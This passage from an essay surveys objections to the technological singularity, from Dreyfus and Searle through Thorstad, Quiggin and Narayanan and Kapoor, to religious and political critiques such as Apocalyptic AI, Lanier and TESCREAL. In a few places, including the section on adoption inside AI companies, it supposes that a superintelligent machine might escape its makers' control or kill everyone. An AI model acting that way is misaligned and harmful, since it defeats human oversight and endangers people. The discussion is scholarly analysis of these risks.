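Some philosophers reject the argument at its first step. Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), held that human skill depends on having a body and a feel for situations, and that nobody can write this down as rules for a computer. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. The answers seem fluent to people outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer could run the right program and still understand nothing. Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, and so passes for intelligent merely by looking up replies.

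Part of Dreyfus's argument was a prediction about what computers could do, so events could refute it. In the 1960s he pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program beat him. Language models now handle much of the everyday talk and common sense that he thought programs would never master, but they do it without the handwritten rules he was criticising. Chalmers had noted that Dreyfus allowed for this possibility, because he accepted that the brain might be a mechanism that works without explicit rules, as neural networks do. So Dreyfus may well have been right about rules, and AI used another method to pass the limit he saw.

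Searle and Block question whether a machine that behaves intelligently would understand anything or be conscious, but their objections do not imply that it would fail at any task. Chalmers therefore defined intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of his argument. A machine that produced superintelligent designs would transform the world whether or not it understood them, because the designs would work equally well. The objections are a more serious problem for Kurzweil's promise that humans will merge with machines. If a computer could reproduce everything a person says and does without being conscious, someone who uploaded their mind to a computer might die and leave behind a convincing imitation.

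The philosopher Alva Noë raised a related objection in *Rage Against the Machine*, a 2024 essay in the magazine *Aeon*. In his view, thinking involves resistance. People who speak a language or play a game also argue about how to do it, and they change the practice as they go. A computer has no concerns of its own and nothing to resist, so he concludes that it does not really talk or play.

Most of this is compatible with any level of performance, and Chalmers's answer to Searle covers it. It would matter more if original research required people to question the rules of their subject. Results in mathematics give a partial test. In November 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open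 since 1859. The proof shows that a machine needs no stake in mathematics to help solve its hardest problems, but not that a machine could decide which problems are worth solving, since people had chosen this one long before.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* noted that the article appeared in the week of that year's Singularity Summit in New York. Allen had previously funded a large brain research institute in Seattle.

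Allen and Greaves's argument was about software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists three ways they thought people might obtain human-level software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They argued that duplicating a brain would still require understanding it. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, for example, does not explain how the parts work together to make the bird fly. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to extend their theories. In passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of arguments, they add that breakthroughs in fields such as neuroscience and cancer research come irregularly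 and do not arrive when people predict them.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software had improved as dramatically as hardware. His main example was a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Of this roughly 43-million-fold speedup, faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. He also repeated his point that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be.

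Neither reply answers the objection directly. The planning problem had a precise definition, so programmers could tell whether a new method was faster, whereas nobody had a definition of cognition to program towards. A short set of instructions can also produce something very hard to understand. The equations that govern the weather fit on a page, but forecasters still struggle to predict it two weeks ahead. AI Impacts found Allen's argument equally hard to assess, because he gave no measure of how fast brain science was moving or how far it had to go.

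AI companies have since trained neural networks on enormous quantities of text, and the resulting systems can do research mathematics although nobody understands in detail how they work. Allen and Greaves had doubted that anyone could build such software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, so AI has passed a limit that this part of their case relied on. Their description of how science advances does not depend on that limit, and neuroscientists are still a long way from a full account of the brain, which matters for anyone who hopes to upload one.

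### More work for each improvement

Another group of critics accepts that machines will become more intelligent than people, but denies that this will lead to runaway growth in intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave six arguments against a singularity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had made similar arguments a year earlier, but in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he answered all six of Walsh's and concluded that a singularity was more likely than Walsh thought.

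Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that doing a task well differs from being able to improve how one does it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped them improve deep learning; people had to do that. Humans also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general, and raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago.

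Yampolskiy thought this was probably the best of the objections. He answered that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research, and would therefore improve its successors if improvement was possible. Like Good's definition, this answer does not specify how large the improvements would be. Walsh's example of a speech recogniser is dated, because language models, unlike speech recognisers, can write computer code, and AI systems now help to improve AI systems. His distinction is still relevant to whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

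Walsh expected each one to be harder. If a system gains half as much with every new generation, it may improve for ever and never do better than double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy replied that diminishing gains can also add up without limit, as they do in the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

This sum eventually exceeds any number, but it grows very slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to reach 10 and more than 272 million to reach 20. If each term stood for a year's work, progress would be too slow to count as an explosion. Yampolskiy's example therefore shows that progress can continue despite diminishing returns, but an explosion would also require each generation to follow more quickly than the last.

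Walsh also argued that the growth of machine intelligence may run into limits. Thinking machines must obey physical laws, and some limits may emerge only in complex systems. For example, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, which suggests that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit, and Walsh saw little reason to assume that it lies far above the human level. Chalmers's guess that human brains are far from any such limit seems more reasonable, since they have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

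Mathematics also limits what a machine can do. If the work a problem requires doubles with every item added to it, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Some problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. Yampolskiy replies convincingly that a superintelligence does not have to solve such problems. People cannot solve them either, so a machine could fail at all of them and still be far ahead of us. Walsh himself noted that much of AI consists of shortcuts that usually work.

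### Thorstad and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made the fullest case that the singularity will not happen. He was willing to assume that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines might approach the human level, but denied only that their intelligence would then grow by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate.

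Ordinary exponential growth is usually too slow to produce the intelligence explosion that believers expect. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and thinks their supporters should provide correspondingly strong evidence.

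One argument against the singularity is that fast growth often ends. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to its history, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion. The curve had described the past well, but it failed because people began to have fewer children, and nothing in the earlier figures showed that they would.

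Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new medicines approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies devoted far more people and money to the research.

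However, falling productivity does not rule out an explosion if machines do the research and each doubling of their speed takes less than twice as much work as the last. Between 1971 and 2014, computing power doubled about 21 times. If the work per doubling rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the last. If the researchers had also doubled in speed each time, each doubling would have taken 57 per cent as long as the one before.

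The economy as a whole looks different. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of the chip figures, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues also estimate that research productivity across the US economy halves every 13 years. If an economy's productivity grows at 1.5 per cent a year, it doubles in about 47 years, and by then the next doubling requires 12 times as much research. Researchers who had only become twice as productive would fall further behind with each doubling. So Thorstad is right about the general trend, but the rate of decline in AI research is what matters. The chip calculation is also too favourable, because it ignores the years needed to build factories.

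Thorstad also questions, independently of research productivity, whether intelligence grows in step with computing power. Computing power has doubled about 25 times in fifty years, a gain of about 33 million times. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, AI systems would now be 33 million times as intelligent as those of the 1970s, and Thorstad asks what that could mean. This is a good question for anyone who uses trends in chips to forecast intelligence, but it does not undermine forecasts based on what AI systems can do.

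Thorstad's conclusion is also narrower than it first seems. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He considers this too slow for most versions of an intelligence explosion, but people living through it could reasonably call it one. His case is strong against a takeoff that lasts days or months. Altman's gradual singularity and the dangers that Yudkowsky and Soares describe do not require growth that reaches infinity.

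### Intelligence on more than one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks it is wrong to picture machines overtaking humans in intelligence. On his blog, The Technium, he argues that no species ranks above the others, because bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as people have. He thinks intelligence has no single ranking either, since there are many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, and pocket calculators have long been superhuman at arithmetic. On this view, "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning, and neither does "an explosion of intelligence".

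Chalmers had anticipated this objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only two abilities, which he calls *G* and *H*. *G* is an ability, perhaps programming, that lets systems with more of it create systems with more still. *H* is something people care about, such as skill at science, and it must rise when *G* rises far enough. If both conditions hold and nothing stops the process, *G* and *H* explode.

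This is a good answer to Kelly, because it accepts that there are many kinds of thinking and depends only on whether some of them improve together. But it also weakens the conclusion, because a machine could become extremely good at programming while its political judgement hardly improved. Chalmers himself doubted that better designers would be happier, though he thought it somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems. Anyone who predicts that an intelligence explosion would cure cancer or conquer the world therefore has to explain why the necessary abilities would improve along with programming skill.

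Walsh doubted that greater speed would lead to greater intelligence, and borrowed Vinge's example of a dog, which is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. Yampolskiy was less sure, because nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training. That objection is hard to take seriously, but he had a better example to show that speed sometimes determines whether a machine can do something at all. The Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise speech as someone talks, but could do so if it ran fast enough.

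Unlike the fast dog, an AI could gain more than speed. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the researcher Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI could develop better mental representations than people have, and so surpass them in the quality of its thinking. Speed would also matter a great deal in a machine that already thought as well as an expert. If a few hundred such machines worked at 100 times human speed, they could do five years of a large research team's thinking in 18 days. The dog argument has force against people who expect faster chips to be enough by themselves, but it has little force when applied to systems that have already mastered research mathematics.

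Walsh also asked why the human level of intelligence should be the tipping point. He argued that people occupy a small part of a range that runs from cockroaches upwards, and that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught us not to think ourselves special. Chalmers partly agreed, because a system well below human level in most respects could start the process if it was good enough at designing better systems. The objection therefore does not rule out a singularity, and if anything it suggests that a machine's general weakness would not show that the danger was still distant.

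### Thinking and experiments

In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 issue on the singularity, the psychologist Steven Pinker remarked that the domed cities and jet-packs predicted in his childhood had never arrived. He added that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that magically solves every problem (quoted by Walsh). Being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it will come. But the absence of jet-packs is not much evidence that other inventions will fail, since people of the same period also imagined video calls, which did arrive.

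Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against the world, and that a faster computer does not speed up those tests. Kelly had made the same argument in 2008, using the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that thinking alone is enough. He said that no mind, however powerful, could work out how ageing happens just by reading everything biologists have published, because much of the necessary information is not there. Finding it requires experiments on cells and patients, which take time.

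This objection does not depend on AI being weak, so AI's achievements do not refute it. Amodei accepts it, and it is the main reason he expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold rather than a thousandfold. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also consistent with it, because mathematicians, unlike biologists, do not have to wait for cells or organisms to grow.

The argument that progress must wait for experiments has much less force in AI research, where most experiments run on computers. These still take time and expensive chips, but nobody has to recruit volunteers or wait for mice to grow old. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen in software while medicine advanced at a more ordinary speed. Kelly and Pinker give good reasons to doubt that all diseases would disappear soon afterwards, but fewer to doubt that machines could become very intelligent. Even a system that understood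 biology well might have to wait for trials to show whether a drug was safe.

### The pace of economies and institutions

In a review of *The Singularity Is Near*, the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that fast progress was confined to computers and communications, and that change elsewhere had "slowed to a crawl" (John Q, 2005, *Singularity draft review*). His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He added that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often moving more slowly, and that nothing in recent biotechnology had affected people's lives as much as penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

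Quiggin took Moore's law seriously, and asked what a thousandfold fall in the price of computing over twenty years would do to the rest of the economy. Computers might do much the same things as before for almost nothing, in which case they would soon stop adding to growth. Or they might take over one industry after another, and each would then improve as fast as computing. In communications, for example, progress had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990. An economy that grew by 70 per cent a year would multiply its output by 14 in five years.

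The outcome depends on how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is exactly 1, people buy twice as much when the price halves, and total spending stays the same. Quiggin called this a knife-edge. Computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. He thought it was a little above 1.

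His knife-edge is blunter than it sounds. With a constant elasticity *e*, and ignoring growth in people's incomes, a thousandfold fall in price multiplies spending on computing by

1000^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Change in spending on computing over 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | falls by half |
| 1 | stays the same |
| 1.1 | doubles |
| 1.5 | rises about 32-fold |

At an elasticity of 1.1, which is above the threshold, computing would still take twenty years to grow from, say, 3 per cent of the economy to 6. At 1.5, it would grow to almost the entire economy in the same period. So Quiggin's guess of a little above 1 is consistent with decades of fairly normal growth, but a moderately higher figure is not. He concluded that the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, though he would not rule out very rapid growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning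 for. Seven years later, in *Singularity review repost*, John Q (2012) saw little need to change what he had written.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres its argument on institutions. It separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the much slower changes in how people and organisations work. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers to make use of a motor at every machine. Adoption is slower still in areas where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital.

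They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to have large effects over decades, with time for people to adapt. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at persuasion or at forecasting political events. New systems could refute that claim about ability, but the argument about adoption would still hold.

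Kapoor and Narayanan moved further from any such limit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they published with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. The three call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. One of their reasons is a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and programs, and open-ended tasks without them.

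The main difficulty for this view is that competition could speed up adoption. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for architects and electricians, but a company can start using a new AI model on the day of its release. If it delays, it may lose customers to a rival that adopts the model sooner. Good AI systems could also do part of the reorganising. But a hospital would still need regulators' approval and its patients' trust, and better software would not speed up either.

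Adoption is fastest inside the AI companies, which need hardly anyone's permission to use their own models for research. Slow adoption in hospitals and schools therefore does little to prevent an intelligence explosion in a laboratory. It would delay the benefits that Kurzweil and Amodei hope for but offer much less protection from the dangers, because a machine that escaped its makers' control would not have to wait for institutions to adopt it.

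## The singularity as a religion or an ideology

Walsh, Thorstad and Pinker questioned whether a singularity could happen. Other critics, many of them scholars of religion or politics, try to explain why people believe in one. Some compare the belief to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and others see it as an ideology that suits the people who build AI.

The religious comparison is best known from the joking phrase "the rapture of the nerds", which alludes to the belief of some evangelical Christians that Jesus will lift the faithful to heaven before the final disasters on earth. The science-fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a novel. Eden noted that critics used the phrase to mock the idea that superintelligence would arrive by about 2045.

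### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci named the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI" and argued that they take their structure from ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, a Jewish work from the decades after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four features of Apocalyptic AI. Believers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated from their biology, because brains learn slowly and bodies die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, and they expect people to enter it by moving their minds into machines.

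The table sets these features beside the ancient texts and beside the warnings of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good and evil powers are at war | Mind is separate from body and better than it | No such division: the machine is indifferent, not evil |
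| Unhappiness with the present | The faithful suffer under unjust rulers | Brains are slow and bodies die | Companies race to build what they cannot control |
| A new world | God makes a new heaven and a new earth | Intelligence spreads through the universe | Machines use the Earth for their own ends |
| New bodies | The dead rise in bodies that cannot decay | People upload their minds or merge with machines | None |

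In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God creates the New Jerusalem. Geraci finds the same two stages in Apocalyptic AI, where a technological paradise on earth comes before the end of biological life. Kurzweil fits this pattern well. He describes the later spread of intelligence as the universe "waking up", and in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) he said he would answer "not yet" to the question of whether God exists.

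The largest difference between Kurzweil's forecast and the Book of Revelation is that Kurzweil expects people to benefit whether or not they believed him, whereas in Revelation God separates the saved from the damned. Kurzweil also supported his forecast with graphs that other people could check and dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares fit this comparison much less well, although their critics often call them prophets of doom. The ancient writers comforted persecuted people by promising that God would soon put things right. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no rescue, and they want governments to prevent what they predict. Jonah is a closer biblical model. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but God spared it because they changed their ways.

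Kurzweil's fit with the four features is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them are very general. The doctors who eradicated smallpox, for example, thought human bodies were too vulnerable and looked forward to a world without the disease. The transfer of minds into machines sets Apocalyptic AI apart, but people can expect an intelligence explosion without believing in such a transfer. Chalmers's argument for AI++ has almost none of the four features.

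In an essay for the same symposium, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, traces both the hope and the despair to anxiety. That may be true of many believers, but an explanation that fits opposite beliefs equally well can't show which is mistaken. Another contributor, Syed Mustafa Ali, criticised Geraci for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

### Science or faith

A belief can resemble a religious one and still rest on good evidence. Two essays in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection that Eden helped to edit, raise the question of evidence. One is the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" Her question is harder to answer for Kurzweil's promise of survival than for his forecasts about chips, because anyone can measure a chip, but no experiment could confirm that an uploaded person had survived. People who uploaded themselves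 would have to trust a theory about what they are, much as Christians trust in the resurrection.

In "Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic", Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that people believe in the singularity on faith, without adequate support from logic or observation. They compared it with the miracles of Christianity, because both are momentous events that are distant in time and that nobody alive has seen. They did not conclude that the singularity would never come. Their criticism is fair to anyone who is certain of a date, but not to Chalmers, who argued step by step and was cautious about dates.

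Transhumanists reply that their outlook comes from the Enlightenment and relies on reason and science rather than faith. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, a statement by Humanity+, one of their main organisations, makes this case and also denies that progress is inevitable. That denial fits Bostrom well, since he has spent much of his career on how technology could go wrong, but it fits Kurzweil less well because he treated accelerating progress as a law.

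Geraci and Robinson argue that people who promise immortal minds play a religious role and compete with the established religions. They do not mean "religious" as an insult. The Catholic Church has entered this competition. In January 2025, two Vatican departments warned in *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI, that putting something people have made in the place of God is idolatry. The note's objection is that people may worship the wrong thing, since a Catholic could hardly object to a belief merely for being religious.

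Pope Leo XIV then devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which was about factory workers, wages and the duties of employers. By choosing that anniversary, the Pope linked AI to an old argument about work and power as well as to theology.

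### Lanier's "cybernetic totalism"

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already joined the religious criticism to a political one. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a set of beliefs that he found among his friends and colleagues and called "cybernetic totalism". He listed six:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
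3. Subjective experience is an illusion or does not matter.
4. Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed.
6. Computers will soon take over matter and life, perhaps in about 2020, and being human will then be impossible or unrecognisably different.

Lanier called the last belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. He thought it followed from the others, and compared it to Marxism because its believers claimed to know where history was bound to go.

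His technical objection was that software was not improving along with hardware. An old laptop of his had taken about an hour to index its files. Ten years later, a far faster machine took all night, because he had more data and some parts of the computer had improved more slowly than others. He saw no evidence that people could write a program able to design its own successors. This objection is much weaker now that language models write software.

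Lanier's argument about responsibility has lasted better. He pointed out that a machine can seem intelligent because people have lowered their standards. He wrote that Americans borrowed money they did not need to get better ratings from the crude programs that scored their credit, making themselves stupid to make the software look smart. He expected technology to bring huge and sudden changes, but insisted that particular people would be responsible for them. He called treating technology as if it acted by itself "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

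Lanier said that there was no difference between an autonomous machine and people giving up their responsibility. That is too strong, because someone who releases an engineered germ is fully responsible for it but can no longer control it. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept everything Lanier says about responsibility, because they blame the companies and want governments to stop them.

Lanier himself feared that if good software stayed scarce, treatments that nearly abolished ageing would remain expensive and only the richest people would get them. He wondered whether the very rich and everyone else would still be recognisable as one species by the middle of the century.

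Some of the people he described accepted the description. On the Extropians' email list, Dan Fabulich called the essay an excellent summary, and Fehlinger (2000), in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, told other members that the essay's target was what they knew as singularitarian thinking. Anders Sandberg thought less of the essay overall but partly agreed about "unconsidered" technological eschatology and admitted writing some of the "badly thought out fluff" himself. In his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil accepts at least one of the six objections, the one about people who deny or dismiss subjective experience.

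### Three liberal futures

Lanier warned that his opponents were not a unified block. The political theorist Apolline Taillandier later worked out some of the divisions in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), which takes the first part of its title from an early essay by Yudkowsky. She studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three pictures of the future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and three different liberal ideas about what drives history:

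- The Promethean future depends on individuals, who use technology to free themselves from every limit.
- The spontaneous future depends on the market, which organises knowledge that is scattered among many people.
- The scalar future depends on reasoning that adds up everybody's interests over the very long term.

Taillandier's distinctions partly explain why people who all hope for a posthuman future disagree about how fast to pursue it. Someone who wants to escape death personally has good reason to hurry. Andreessen, who trusts markets, called slowing AI down a form of murder. But Bostrom, who adds up interests over the long term, argued in a 2003 paper that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He reached that figure by counting all the people who might live if humanity spread through space.

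Taillandier also argues that transhumanists expect both continuity and radical change. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, they claim the Enlightenment as their heritage and point out that people have always used tools, but they also predict a complete break with human history. This makes their position hard to attack, because they can stress the continuity to critics who find the future they describe alarming and the break to those who find it dull.

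Taillandier places all three futures within the attempts to remake liberalism after the Second World War. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, is more worried about how such ideas have developed since. He describes a political "up wing" whose members dream of overcoming every natural limit, and examines its influence on authoritarian ideologies and its growing links to power.

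### TESCREAL

The best-known political criticism puts all these groups together. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why companies had made AGI their goal. Their answer was a bundle of ideologies that they called TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, spells out the acronym. The letters stand for:

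- transhumanism;
- extropianism, the optimistic Californian version of it;
- singularitarianism;
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading enhanced minds through space;
- rationalism, here the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing;
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good by careful calculation;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

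Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the work on AGI come from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose members wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In their view, its racism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people are still widespread among those who want to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm people who are already disadvantaged and concentrate power, while the builders avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which they can test for safety, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything.

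Transhumanism has an undisputed historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who made the word "transhumanism" known in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But the movement has other ancestors too. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* quotes the French philosopher Condorcet, who wondered in the eighteenth century whether people might one day die only from accidents or very slow decay, and Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could be embalmed and revived later. Neither Bostrom's choice of flattering ancestors nor Gebru and Torres's choice of shameful ones shows what people in AI laboratories believe today. Finding that out would take interviews or surveys.

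Present-day transhumanists also reply that they want individuals to decide for themselves, whereas the old eugenicists forced sterilisation on people. This answers the charge of coercion but not fully the charge of contempt, because someone can respect another person's choices and still rank human lives by intelligence.

Yudkowsky is a further difficulty for the bundle. Gebru and Torres use it to explain the race to build AGI, but he belongs to at least three of the seven groups and wants an international ban on building superintelligence. They could fairly reply that he helped to start the race, since the founders of DeepMind found one of their first investors through his institute's Singularity Summit. The bundle may therefore explain the origins of the ambition to build AGI better than it predicts what any believer will do about it. Globaia notes in a summary of the paper that not everyone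 connected with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

### Prophecy as a way to gain power

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". In his account, company leaders warn that AI could end humanity and then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. Each company says it must hurry because a rival would be less careful, which leaves the public no time to decide anything.

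O'Sullivan also describes how people can make a future seem inevitable. Executives talk about AGI as something that will happen whatever people decide. Investors fund it because it seems close, researchers move to the areas that get funding, and governments delay rules that might hold back their own companies. Other kinds of AI are then left short of funding. In this account, the prediction comes true because it attracted resources, not because it was accurate.

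O'Sullivan's main complaint is the neglect of harms that AI already causes, such as warehouse software that sets a worker's route and times the breaks, and the trauma of people in poor countries who look at violent images all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. In TIME, Gebru makes a similar point about these workers, saying that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved. O'Sullivan thinks governments have followed the prophets. He cites a 2023 American executive order that put its strictest demands on the largest future models, and a British taskforce on extreme risks. The American example was out of date when he published, because President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025.

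The argument also depends on attention to one danger reducing attention to others, an assumption researchers can test. O'Sullivan's remedies overlap with those of the people he criticises. He suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would support both. He also grants that Bostrom put a confused set of fears into a rigorous framework, and that abstract work on control later helped more practical policy discussions.

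### From newspapers to government documents

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, the sociologist of technology Vassilis Galanos (2019) looked for evidence that such talk had influenced governments. Galanos compiled a chronology of public warnings about AI made between 2014 and 2018 by people such as Hawking and Musk, and traced them into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls these people "expanding experts" because they were authorities in one field who spoke about another. AI specialists were mostly absent from the debates, and Galanos recommended that governments include them. Galanos also recommended that scholars examine the links between the expanding experts and the new institutes for studying future risks.

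A chronology of this kind can show that a warning came before a document, and that officials knew of the warning if they cited it, but not that the document would have been different without it. Officials may cite a famous physicist to add prestige to a policy they had already chosen, and progress in AI during those years could have prompted both the warnings and the policies. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare successive drafts, interview the officials or look at countries where the warnings got little coverage.

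AI researchers also raised the alarm, not only outsiders. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote the 2014 warning in *The Independent* with Hawking, and many leading AI researchers signed the open letter of 2015. By 2023 Hinton was also warning about AI, which made it much harder to argue that the alarm came from people who did not understand the technology.

Galanos took up Hinton's case in a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*. It describes groups ranging from "singularitarians" to "job-displacementarians", each competing to make its own account of the danger the accepted one. Specialists in neural networks had once avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared unrealistic expectations. Galanos argues that Hinton's return to the label, and his new role as a commentator on existential risk, helped to make neural networks and AI mean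 the same thing to the public and to lawmakers. That may well be how the vocabulary changed, but it doesn't settle whether Hinton is right about the danger.

### Who profits

O'Sullivan says that in the end "all this is about" profit. A company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook ordinary measures such as earnings. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI, which some estimates valued at $500 billion in 2025. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he soon returned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that saving humanity was never the real aim. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) more cautiously suggests that people keep discussing AGI partly because of business motives and partly because of science fiction.

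The charge fits some facts, but private messages count against its simplest form. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. Altman was not trying to impress investors or the public in this email, which a lawsuit made public years later, so he probably believed what he went on to say in public. But the email supports O'Sullivan's other claim, because it already contains the argument that a responsible company has to win the race.

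Like boosters, the charities and institutes that study extinction have something to gain, since they depend on donors who fear it. O'Sullivan argues that effective altruists spread their concerns by funding research and placing people in government. Grba (2025) likewise charges in *Insidious Imaginaries* that institutes close to the industry help it spread speculation. People who play down the dangers can have interests too. For example, strict rules would cost the companies Andreessen invests in.

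If every side has a motive, comparing motives cannot show which side is right. It is more useful to look at people who had little to gain, or something to lose, by speaking. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote. Joy called for limits on technology while he was chief scientist of a computer firm, Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Eden paid for his own research. They could still be wrong, but commercial interest does not explain their views.

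### Whether the origin of a belief matters

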